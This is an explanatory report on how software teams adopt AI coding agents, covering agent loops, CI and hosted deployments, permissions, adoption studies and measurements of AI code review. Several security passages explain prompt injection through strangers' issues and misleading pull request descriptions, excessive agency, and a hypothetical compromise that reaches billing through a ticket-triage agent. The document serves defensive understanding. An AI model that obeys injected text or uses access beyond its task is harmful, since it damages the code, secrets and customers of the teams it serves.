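# First uses of AI coding agents in software teams: tasks, access and remaining risks

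## What is a coding agent, and where does it enter software work?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands and act on a code repository, which holds a program's files and their history. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A company can give an agent a whole programming job, but many start with smaller tasks, such as commenting on a colleague's code change, labelling incoming bug reports, adding a few tests or writing a page of documentation. These tasks belong to different stages of a routine that software teams followed long before agents existed.

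### One bug, from ticket to release

Suppose a customer orders a lamp from an online shop on 31 January, and the confirmation page promises delivery on 31 February. She complains, and someone in customer support writes a ticket. A ticket, or issue, is a written report of a bug, request or task in a tracker such as GitHub Issues or Jira. The ticket then goes through triage, the sorting of new tickets. The person on triage duty labels it as a bug, checks whether anyone has already reported the problem, gives it high priority and routes it to the team responsible for delivery dates.

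A developer on that team makes a branch, a separate line of work where her changes affect nobody else. She finds that the program adds one to the month and leaves the day unchanged. She fixes this and writes a test, a short piece of code that feeds in 31 January and fails if the result is not a real date. Then she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that colleagues can review before anyone merges it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request shows the discussion, the results of automated checks and a line-by-line view of what would change.

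Opening the pull request starts a continuous integration (CI) workflow, an automated job that runs when something happens in a repository. The machine that runs the job is called the runner. If the runner is one of GitHub's own, GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run. The workflow copies the shop's code onto the machine and runs all the tests, including the old ones, since a fix for February may break December.

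A colleague reads the change and comments on one line, asking what happens in a leap year. The developer adjusts the code, the tests run again, the colleague approves, and the developer merges the branch into the main version. Customers still see the old page until a release, which another workflow often carries out by copying the finished program to the shop's servers. That workflow needs a secret, which is a password, key or token that lets software act on a service.

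### The loop

A language model by itself only continues text, so it relies on the software around it, which developers call the harness, to open files and run tests. Willison describes the process in *How coding agents work*. The harness first gives the model a description of the available tools and the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains such a request, the harness executes it and puts the result into the next prompt, the text that the model receives. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so the harness resends the whole exchange each time, with the newest result at the end.

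*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this cycle. Codex assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. Codex carries out any requested call, appends the output and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each part of the initial prompt also has a role label, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The system's text ranks highest, followed by the developer's, the user's and the model's own earlier messages.

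To repair the shop's failing date test, an agent would run the tests, read the error, search for the files that compute dates, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives roughly these steps for such a request. Nobody sets this sequence in advance. If the second run fails for a new reason, the new error goes into the prompt and the agent tries something else.

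Autocomplete only suggests the next few words or lines where the developer is typing, and nothing runs unless she runs it. According to Anthropic, inline assistants see only the current file, while an agent can search the whole project and make matching edits in several places. In *AI Coding Agent*, Osmani compares a chatbot to a friend who gives driving directions and a coding agent to a hired driver, a comparison that also fits autocomplete.

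An agent is harder to distinguish from a fixed script, because both can do the same job. GitHub's introduction to workflows mentions labelling new issues as ordinary automation, while GitHub's *About Copilot automations* mentions it as work for an agent. A script follows a rule, such as attaching the label "bug" to any issue that contains the word "crash". That script would miss a complaint from a customer that the shop had promised her a day that is not in the calendar, but a language model probably would not. With an agent, however, the team can no longer read a script to know what will happen. Microsoft's security researchers contrast workflows that execute predefined logic with ones in which a model interprets ordinary language and then chooses the next action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security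 agencies in five countries, warns that agents may act differently even when the prompts appear identical.

### Where agents run

On a developer's own machine, Claude Code works in the terminal, the window where developers type commands, and it can run any command that the developer could. Willison points out that this includes harmful commands, which the agent may run if it makes a poor decision or someone manipulates it. The developer is usually present, though, and can choose how often the agent must ask for permission. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and command. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in an automatic mode, where a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking her. She can reverse the agent's file edits afterwards, but not its changes to a database or another remote system.

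An agent can also run inside a CI workflow. When a pull request arrives, the workflow starts and one of its steps calls an agent, either alongside the usual tests or instead of them. No one is there to answer the agent's questions as it runs. What it can access depends on how the team has configured the workflow. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive the code, the text of issues and pull requests, a GitHub token, cloud credentials, and keys for publishing software packages. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of such workflows from GitHub and inferred that most of them do review or triage.

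Vendors also host agents. In the service described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a user assigns an issue to Copilot, which works in the background in a temporary environment until it has produced a branch or a pull request. Each task is limited to one repository and one branch, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. The environment runs on GitHub Actions, which also runs GitHub's CI workflows, so there is no sharp distinction between a hosted agent and an agent in CI. Much of the practical difference is in who sets the defaults. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor: when Copilot opens a pull request, the repository's workflows don't run until a person approves them, because workflows may have access to secrets. This wait slows the work down, and *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators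 remove it.

The same coding agent product can run in several places. OpenAI offers Codex as a local program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, and Claude Code works in both the terminal and CI.

### Who can start an agent

A developer who types a request knows that she has started an agent and has some idea of what it will read, but an event can also start an agent without a developer making a request. A team that uses Copilot automations writes the task once, and the agent performs it whenever the trigger occurs, such as every night or each time someone opens an issue. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added comments on issues and pull requests as triggers. On a public repository, a stranger can usually open an issue or leave a comment. If either triggers an agent, the stranger has both started it and supplied part of what it reads.

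GitHub has guarded against this by offering its own automations only in private and internal repositories and by having them ignore, by default, events from anyone without write access (permission to change the code). A team can allow outsiders' events by turning off one setting, as GitHub's *Using automations* describes. Among workflows that teams configure themselves, Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of those triggered by an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them. These restrictions control who can start the agent but not whose text it reads, so a trusted developer may still ask it to look into a ticket written by a stranger.

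Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the task and the material together in one prompt. Labels can influence how much weight the model gives a passage, but they cannot guarantee that the model treats it only as information.

### Two meanings of "limited"

A limited deployment is one where the agent only comments, labels or proposes, and a person must accept any change to the code. In the lamp example, an agent might label the ticket, ask the question about leap years, or even write the correction and open the pull request, as long as a colleague has to approve it. Studies of such deployments often report an acceptance rate, the share of an agent's comments or suggestions that developers act on. Studies calculate this rate differently, so two rates may not be comparable.

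One setting can determine whether a deployment is limited. Many teams require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. Since 2026, GitHub has let administrators count Copilot's approval towards that number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. If a team turns it on and requires only one approval, a person may still press the merge button, but the rule no longer ensures that a second person has read the change.

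"Limited" can also describe either an agent's task or its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and, separately, never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. A team can easily follow the first piece of advice and neglect the second. An agent that only attaches labels has a small task, but it has large permissions if its token also allows it to rewrite the code. Conversely, an agent may study an entire repository and draft a difficult repair without being able to change any of its files.

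An agent's permissions, rather than its task, limit the damage it can do. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that it can introduce. In one of their hypothetical cases, an organisation gives an agent the simple task of triaging customer support tickets. It grants the agent broad access at the outset and adds a scheduling component from another company without checking it properly. An attacker who takes over that component reaches account management through the agent, then billing and refunds, even though the agent's task is still only ticket triage.

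OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security flaws, uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's faulty or manipulated output lead to a damaging action. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists the root causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A human approval step addresses only the excess autonomy, and only for actions that wait for approval. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third.

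The traditional remedy for excessive permissions is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. But Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 19% of the workflows that an issue or comment can trigger explicitly declare what the agent's token may do. The others may still be safe, since a repository's default permissions can be narrow, but nobody can tell whether they are from the workflow file alone.

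An agent with few permissions can still do larger tasks through staged writes, in which the agent requests a change it cannot make itself and a separate process checks and applies it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in CI, uses this approach. By default, the agent can read the repository but has no secrets and cannot write. It saves its requested changes to a file, and a separate job with its own permissions scans them and applies only the kinds of change that the team declared in advance. Because software does this checking, a label can be added to a ticket without human review, but a person must still review and merge a pull request. GitHub notes that this description covers only the default set-up, and that any custom steps or integrations a team adds need separate review.

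## Which tasks do organisations give agents first, and do they keep them?

Agents mostly review code and sort tickets in CI workflows, but they mostly write code on developers' own machines. Whether an organisation starts agents on modest tasks therefore depends partly on where it first uses them.

### Agents in public repositories

The broadest evidence about CI comes from GHAgentCI, a dataset that Ogenrwot and colleagues built from public code. They found past or present agent workflows in 6,345 of 196,938 GitHub repositories, or about 3%. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. They selected the repositories in October 2026, requiring at least 300 commits (saved changes) and at least one in the past year, and excluded copies of other projects. Their program then searched the history of each repository's workflow files for signs of twelve named agents, such as a command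 that starts Codex. A stored key for a model provider did not count by itself, because ordinary programs that call a language model also have such keys.

Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. They confirmed 96% of the matches on vendors' ready-made workflow steps but only 82% of those on typed commands, some of which only installed an agent or mentioned its name. They also read 200 workflows that contained words such as "agent" but that the program had not matched, and found that eleven of them ran an agent.

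In the latest snapshot, from October 2026, the repositories held 9,265 agent workflows. The researchers inferred that 38.4% of these were for review, 34.4% for triage and only 5.7% for implementing changes, though they regard the task labels as exploratory. These are shares of workflows, so a project with five triage workflows counts five times. The workflows in place at that time may also not be the ones each team tried first.

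Such tasks suit CI, because a label or a comment is an obvious response to a new ticket or pull request. A developer who wants a new feature can ask the agent in her terminal, and that work shows up in commits. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) classified 790 commits that developers had made with Claude Code, and found more new work than upkeep. New features made up 35.7%, bug fixes 29.9%, documentation 10.9% and tests 5.4%. The figure for tests is probably too low, because each commit received one label and a test that arrives with a feature counts as part of the feature. Still, the share of features is high compared with the 17% found in an earlier study of commits by people.

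### How long the workflows last

Many teams soon remove their agents from CI. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of adopting repositories remove all their agent workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Another 174 repositories removed theirs on the day they added them. The estimate uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each repository only for as long as the researchers could observe it, so one that added an agent in September 2026 counts only towards the estimate for the first weeks. About 72% of all the repositories still had an agent workflow in October 2026, most likely because many had adopted one recently.

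A missing file does not show why it is missing. The agent's comments may have been useless or too expensive, or the team may have moved the workflow to a shared file in another repository, which the program would record as abandonment. In some cases, a single decision affected many repositories. The software company Pulumi dropped Copilot setup files from 33 repositories together, and 32 repositories for packages in R, a language for statistics, stopped on the same day in September. A team that deletes its Copilot setup file may still use Copilot, because the file only prepares the environment for the agent. The dataset also excludes private code, where a company may have paid for an agent and told its staff to use it.

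Two other studies of GitHub seem to show more lasting use, but they measured different things. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,248 instruction files for GitHub Agentic Workflows. Of the files with at least 120 days of observed activity, 78.2% still received updates in the fourth month. Requiring 120 days of activity probably excludes most of the workflows that teams gave up early. The updates also show that the surviving workflows need upkeep. Their instructions have a median length of 556.5 words, so they are more than quick prompts.

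*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) tracked the files in which teams write rules and coding standards for their AI tools. Across 441 repositories, teams added to this configuration but rarely changed what was already there, and they never modified 73.8% of the files after the first commit. The contrast with CI may arise because a forgotten rules file does no visible harm, whereas a workflow keeps posting comments and using paid model calls until someone removes it.

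### What developers and companies report

Surveys also cover private companies, but they rely on self-reports, and much of the recent material comes from firms that sell tools to developers.

More than 49,000 people took part in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, according to its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* found that 31% of respondents used agents at work, including 14% who used them daily. Among respondents who ruled out AI for some part of their work, 59% ruled it out for committing and reviewing code, 44% for testing, 39% for documenting code and 29% for writing it. These respondents objected less to AI writing code than to AI reviewing it, even though an AI reviewer that only comments doesn't change the code. Some may have objected to AI committing code, which the question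 grouped with reviewing.

By April 2026, the share of respondents using agents had risen to 59%, and daily use to 37%, according to a shorter survey of about 1,100 people. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making unapproved system changes. These two figures measure different things, since a developer could let an agent work alone for an hour and still insist on approving its changes.

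Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that those who develop with AI use it mainly to generate code in familiar areas (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Developers seem much more hesitant to use AI for tasks that touch the live system than for tasks that are merely large. Our World in Data, which charts these surveys, warns that they are not random samples, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026. The rise in use is too steep to be an accident of sampling, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

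JetBrains, which sells code editors and its own coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. In its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents also estimated that agents alone had written an average of about 47% of their code in the previous month, and about 22% of developers put the agents' share above 80%. The average is rough, since respondents chose from ranges and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

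Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025 with the research firm Material. In the resulting report, *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations used agents for production code, the code that customers rely on, and 42% trusted agents to lead development work under human oversight. Leaders reported time savings at almost the same rate for writing code (59%), research and documentation (59%), review and testing (59%), and planning (58%). Anthropic takes this to mean that teams find value wherever they apply agents, but the leaders may have given a general impression without measuring each activity.

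### Gradual and sudden rollouts

As of 2026, many firms have given agents work that goes far beyond comments, labels and drafts, and some never started with those tasks. Accounts of individual companies include examples of both.

Vaadin, a Finnish software company with 101 employees, comes closest to the gradual progression. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few developers there tried agents on their own before the company held a workshop in December 2025. Staff first applied the workshop's lessons to planning, prototyping and help with review, and later to production code. The whole progression took only a few months. By March 2026 the company had counted 230 AI-assisted pull requests in three repositories, and developers had merged 219 of them. Several of the paper's authors work for the companies in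 the study, including Vaadin and Siemens, so these are partly insiders' accounts.

The French healthcare technology company Doctolib also began cautiously, but it limited the number of people instead of the tasks. It tried Claude Code with 30 engineers and then gave it to the entire development team. One modest use is in CI, where every code change starts a job that updates the technical documentation. Anthropic, which presents Doctolib as a success story, credits the rollout with features that ship 40% faster but does not explain how the figure was measured.

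Siemens let 500 volunteers use Claude Code on about 20 industrial software projects from November 2025 to March 2026. Code generation was the most common use, reported by 90% of respondents, followed by refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does (72%), documentation (67%), bug fixing (63%) and tests (57%). Mersch and colleagues found that 91.6% were satisfied with the tool, but only 50.9% of the feedback expressed high trust in its output. Because the participants were volunteers and 70% were senior, their answers may be more favourable than those of a whole workforce.

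At another company, agents wrote code first and reviewed it later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers, none of whom worked for the firm, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The share the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%, and output per developer had nearly doubled in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Having agents comment on code, supposedly a modest task, was this firm's response to the volume of code that agents wrote.

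Recently created projects have often used agents from the start. Robbes and colleagues had found traces of agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same team, applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found traces in 72% to 76%. Among the new projects with agent files in the repository, 41% showed agent involvement in more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older ones. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and the people who make such tools are unusually keen to use agents. Even so, a project that used an agent in its first week had no existing routine into which to introduce it gradually.

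### Do the reasons for starting small hold up?

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for adopting agents in steps. A team might begin with an agent that only sorts proposed changes by risk and leaves human review as it is. A defence contractor could stop there because it must keep its chain of human approvals, while a start-up in a hurry might go on to rely on the agent's own reviews. Advocates of modest first tasks usually argue that the output is easy to undo, a person checks it before it reaches the code, and the results are easy to measure.

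Anyone with the right permissions can delete a label or a comment, and an unmerged pull request leaves the main version untouched, but other software may act on an agent's output before a person sees it. Khelifi and colleagues describe such an arrangement in the repository for .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Every 12 hours, an agent investigates failed CI runs and files issues about them. A repair agent reads the issues, then attempts fixes and opens draft pull requests, or asks the responsible people for help. People review the drafts, so a mistaken issue is unlikely to damage the product, but it can still trigger a pointless repair and waste a maintainer's time before anyone deletes it.

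The same project shows how a team can learn from mistakes that do little harm. A third agent reads the other two agents' output and the maintainers' feedback, then proposes better instructions. After an attempt to change a cryptography test was rejected, it proposed a rule that sends such cases to specialists, and the project adopted the rule after review. This is a good reason to start agents on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

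Human review is a weaker reason for choosing small tasks, because people can review large ones too. Vaadin put its agent-written production code through the same review as everyone else's. It matters more whether reviewers have time, which depends on how much the agent produces. An agent that proposes one repair a week may need less attention than one that leaves five comments on every pull request. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the doubled load fell on reviewers after the sudden rollout, yet the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. However, the researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment.

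Their results also suggest a reason to start early that depends little on the size of the task. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she gained experience. Staff need time to practise, and a company can give them that time through either a small pilot group or small tasks.

The effects of agents are hard to measure. A team can count the labels that people correct or the pull requests that they merge, but these counts may miss other changes in how the team works. At He and colleagues' firm, the number of merged pull requests reflected the faster output but not the shift from human to automated review. Developers' own estimates are also unstable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that Atlassian, which makes Jira, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours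 a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. A manager who used such a survey to judge a pilot could not tell whether the savings had shrunk, developers had grown used to them, or different people had answered.

How easy a task is to check is also separate from how risky it is. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Teams can choose different first tasks depending on which standard they use. A correction to the lamp shop's delivery dates changes what customers see, but a test can show in seconds whether 31 January still leads to 31 February. A page of documentation cannot break the shop, but someone has to compare it with the code to find any mistakes.

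## How useful are agents as code reviewers?

A review comment doesn't change the code, but a developer has to read it and check whether it is right. An agent's usefulness as a reviewer therefore depends on which bugs it finds and how much of developers' time it wastes. The best agents of mid-2026 found most of the known bugs in a large collection of open-source changes, including many that human reviewers had missed. The evidence on wasted time is older, and it is harder to interpret because studies define a useful comment differently.

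### From pull request to comment

The simplest AI reviewers send a language model one request for each changed file. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular example, ChatGPT-CodeReview, which runs as a step in a CI workflow. It starts when someone opens, reopens or updates a pull request, unless the team has restricted it to pull requests with a certain label. It gets the diff, the list of added and removed lines, by comparing the newest version of the branch with the version the branch started from. It skips files on an ignore list, splits up changes that are too long for the model, and posts the model's answer below the last change in each file. The model receives little besides the diff, so in the lamp shop it would receive the line that adds one to the month, but not a function in another file that might already correct impossible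 dates.

Newer agents gather much more context before they draft review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace in March 2026. CodeRabbit copies the repository and builds a code graph, a map of which parts of the program depend on which others. It runs more than 25 conventional tools, including security scanners and linters, which check code against fixed rules. It also collects related tickets from GitHub or Jira, the team's settings, and its notes from developers' earlier feedback. It can search the web for documentation on unfamiliar libraries.

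Some companies divide the drafting of review comments among several agents. The Indian online pharmacy 1mg built its own review tool, DeputyDev, which Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intuition to Evidence*. When a developer opens a pull request, specialised agents examine it in parallel for security flaws, errors, slow code, missing documentation and other problems. Several of them can open files and search the repository. A final step removes duplicate comments, discards suggestions that seem invalid and merges comments about the same line.

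Filtering can also happen before the model looks for problems. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer at Huawei that first uses a conventional parser to find out what the code does, then runs only the checks that could apply. For instance, it skips the check for unreleased memory if the code never reserves any. To show why this is needed, the researchers gave a general model a short C function and a list of security weaknesses, and asked which were present. The model reported that an attacker could inject operating system commands, although the function issued none.

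Most agents attach their comments to the relevant lines, sometimes with replacement code that the developer can apply directly. They seldom test a suspected problem before reporting it. In an experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 spent most of its turns reading and searching code, and executed code in only 9.7% of them. Much of the feedback is therefore based on reading alone, and the developer may have to test it herself.

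### What developers told CodeRabbit

When developers reply to CodeRabbit, they reject its comments more often than they accept them. Lin and colleagues examined 31,073 pairs of comments and replies from 10,191 pull requests in 239 public repositories. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Accepting a comment could mean changing the code or opening a ticket for later, so some accepted comments may never have led to a fix.

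The researchers read 297 of the pairs to develop their categories, and GPT-5.1 classified the rest. Its labels agreed well with theirs, but its instructions made rejection the default. A reply counted as discussion only if it addressed another person by username, and as acceptance only if the developer agreed or intended to act. A developer who only asked the agent to explain its comment would therefore have counted as rejecting it.

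Of the 17,500 rejected comments, 42.0% were technically valid but unwelcome. In 23.7% of rejections, the developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose. For example, one developer who was told to add error handling replied that a prototype did not need any. In another 18.3% of rejections, the developer preferred a different style.

The remaining 58.0% of rejections concerned invalid comments, which made up about a third of all comments with replies. Most were false alarms (43.3% of rejections). In one, CodeRabbit warned that a program might keep loading pages forever, and the developer explained that the server signals when there are no more pages. The rest fell outside the purpose of the pull request (10.0%) or raised issues the team had already dealt with (4.7%).

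More context would prevent only some of CodeRabbit's false alarms. In 43.0% of them, it misinterpreted the design or behaviour of the whole system, and in 10.3% it overlooked code in another file. But in 43.4% it misinterpreted the code under review.

CodeRabbit also comments on different things than human reviewers do. About 76% of its comments concerned how the program behaves, and the rest concerned how easy the code is to understand and maintain. Lin and colleagues contrast this with an older Microsoft finding that only about 15% of human review comments point to a possible defect. Developers rejected both kinds of CodeRabbit comment at almost the same rate, but for different reasons. A claim about a bug can be plainly false, while a suggestion to reorganise a function is usually a matter of judgement. Developers found 35.1% of the comments about behaviour invalid, compared with 25.1%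 of those about maintenance, where they more often disagreed about style or priorities.

The main problem with these figures is that most comments drew no reply. The study covers only about 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit had posted in the selected repositories. A developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying, and one who disagrees may ignore it. The true acceptance rate would be 3.4% if developers had ignored all the other comments and 94% if they had silently acted on all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true rate cannot be determined from the replies alone.

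The study included only projects where people had addressed CodeRabbit by name in more than 20 pull requests, which left out teams that tried it briefly and gave up. That probably raises the acceptance rate, while the silent fixes lower it. Over the 25 months of data, which end in September 2025, the share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the underlying models have improved since then.

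### Resolved, accepted and repaired

Studies of other review agents report rates from below 1% to 84%. The tools differ in quality, but the studies also count different events.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories. Developers marked the discussion thread as resolved on GitHub for 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. However, marking a thread as resolved only closes the discussion, and a developer may do it because she has fixed the code, disagrees with the comment or wants to tidy the page.

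A comment can also be useful even if its thread is left unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which developers had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but left the thread open. In another 112 the code was intentionally written that way, and in 67 the comment was incorrect. They call resolution an imperfect proxy for usefulness.

Copilot's higher rate does not show that it reviews better than Codex. Only 18.1% of its resolved comments concerned missing or faulty functions, compared with 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's suggested other approaches or corrections to documentation. A developer can correct a misleading sentence in seconds but may need an hour to investigate a suspected bug. Comments that included replacement code led to a positive response 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for other comments. A team that judges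 its agent by resolved threads may therefore prefer one that makes small, easy suggestions.

Sun and colleagues used a stricter test, checking whether the code later changed as suggested in the comment. They collected 22,326 comments by AI review tools in 178 repositories and analysed a subset from four tools in detail. One language model identified the comments with a specific suggestion, and another compared each suggestion with the later code. Developers made the suggested changes for between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments in the same repositories and period.

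Most of these tools used OpenAI models that are now several generations old, so the low rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison between tools is less dated. Tools that commented on particular lines had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while those that commented on a whole file reached at most 4.2%. About 40% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments contained no specific suggestion, so developers could not have acted on them.

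Developers at Beko, a home appliance company based in Istanbul, had to label every comment from a GPT-4 review tool before they finished a pull request. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, report that the developers labelled 73.8% of the comments as resolved. This is close to Copilot's rate on GitHub, but at Beko "resolved" meant that the developer had implemented the suggestion. Faulty comments and those set aside for other reasons had separate labels. The "resolved" label is therefore better evidence of a repair than a closed thread is, though it depends on developers labelling carefully. Most of the developers surveyed saw only a minor improvement in code quality, and pull requests took longer to close on average after Beko adopted the tool.

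The highest rate comes from Huawei, where developers accepted up to 84% of the comments from a security reviewer built by Peng and colleagues. It checks for a limited list of weaknesses and runs only the relevant checks, so it has fewer chances to annoy people. Google's AutoCommenter also has a narrow task, flagging violations of the company's written coding guidelines, but its estimated resolution rate is only about 40%. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), which cites that figure, notes that recent industrial studies differ mainly in how they measure usefulness. Some measure how many edits developers apply, while others measure how many comments a reviewer forwards to the author or how long a pull request takes to close.

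At 1mg, 85% of 228 developers wanted DeputyDev to go on reviewing their pull requests, and only four people opposed this. Kumar and colleagues also report that review and completion times for pull requests fell by an average of 31.8% between two six-month periods. However, the review agent was already running in the first period and the company added the code-writing tool in the second, so the drop does not measure the review agent's effect. The reported acceptance rate of 35% to 38% is for code that DeputyDev wrote, not for its review comments.

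A problem may remain even after a developer has implemented an agent's suggestion. Suppose an agent comments that an order placed on 31 January gets a delivery date of 31 February. The developer first reformats the line, so GitHub marks the comment as outdated, but the date is still wrong. She then adds a special rule for February, which fixes the agent's example, but an order placed on 31 March still gets a delivery date of 31 April. Next, she moves the calculation into a shared function that accounts for the length of every month, which fixes the fault. A week later, a colleague simplifies that function and the fault returns, but the thread is still marked as resolved.

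*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) works through a similar sequence and argues that "resolved" should always refer to a particular version of the code. Alenezi tested the idea on artificial histories of small programs with 441 review comments. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed was wrong in 460 of the 631 cases where the fault was still present. He constructed the histories to contain such cases, so the test cannot measure how often this happens on GitHub.

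His experiment suggests that running several tests per comment is a better check. Rerunning only the reviewer's example whenever the relevant code changed still left 37% of the remaining faults marked as fixed, because the example passed after a partial repair. With three tests per comment, the share fell to 11%. The lamp shop would need to keep tests for January, March and a leap year, and rerun them after every change to the shared function. That is too much work for every comment, but a team could do it for a sample to find out how many of its "resolved" comments led to lasting repairs.

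### How many bugs agents find

None of these rates accounts for the bugs an agent misses. To measure those, researchers start with bugs that people have already found and fixed. They trace each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, ask an agent to review that pull request, and check whether any comment identifies the bug.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 bugs from open-source Python projects. The best system found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although language models acting as judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. An agent can therefore give sensible advice and still miss a serious bug. The usefulness score is less certain than the detection score, because three human experts who labelled a sample of comments often disagreed.

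Newer models do considerably better. Yang and colleagues built a larger test, CRBugBench, with 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were discovered later. The agents could explore the repository but were not told that the change contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five highest-ranked comments. Each review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. An agent with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

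The two benchmarks are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. Both tested the small model GPT-5 mini and included bugs that had escaped human review. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench. The set-ups differed, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the higher scores in CRBugBench are due in large part to better models and to including bugs that human reviewers had also noticed.

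For a team whose members already review each other's code, the bugs that reviewers miss matter most. The Opus 5 agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 79.6% of those they had caught. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, while people alone would catch 50%. The figure for people alone is 50% because the researchers built the test with equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The agent would add less in a project where careful reviewers miss few bugs.

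After adjusting for other differences, the researchers also found that people were better at spotting maintenance problems, while agents were better at spotting severe bugs. Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. Some agents trusted a misleading description of the change. The author of a pull request writes that description, so a hostile author could use it to manipulate the agent.

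Performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company than on the public repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public code, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in performance. The rest may be because the models lacked specialist knowledge or were familiar with the well-known public projects from training. Companies should therefore test an agent on their own past bugs before relying on the public scores.

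A GitHub setting lets Copilot's approval count towards the number required for a merge. An agent that misses more than a third of the bugs people overlook can help a human reviewer, but its approval is weak evidence that a change is safe. Pereira and colleagues likewise advise teams to use agents to assist reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

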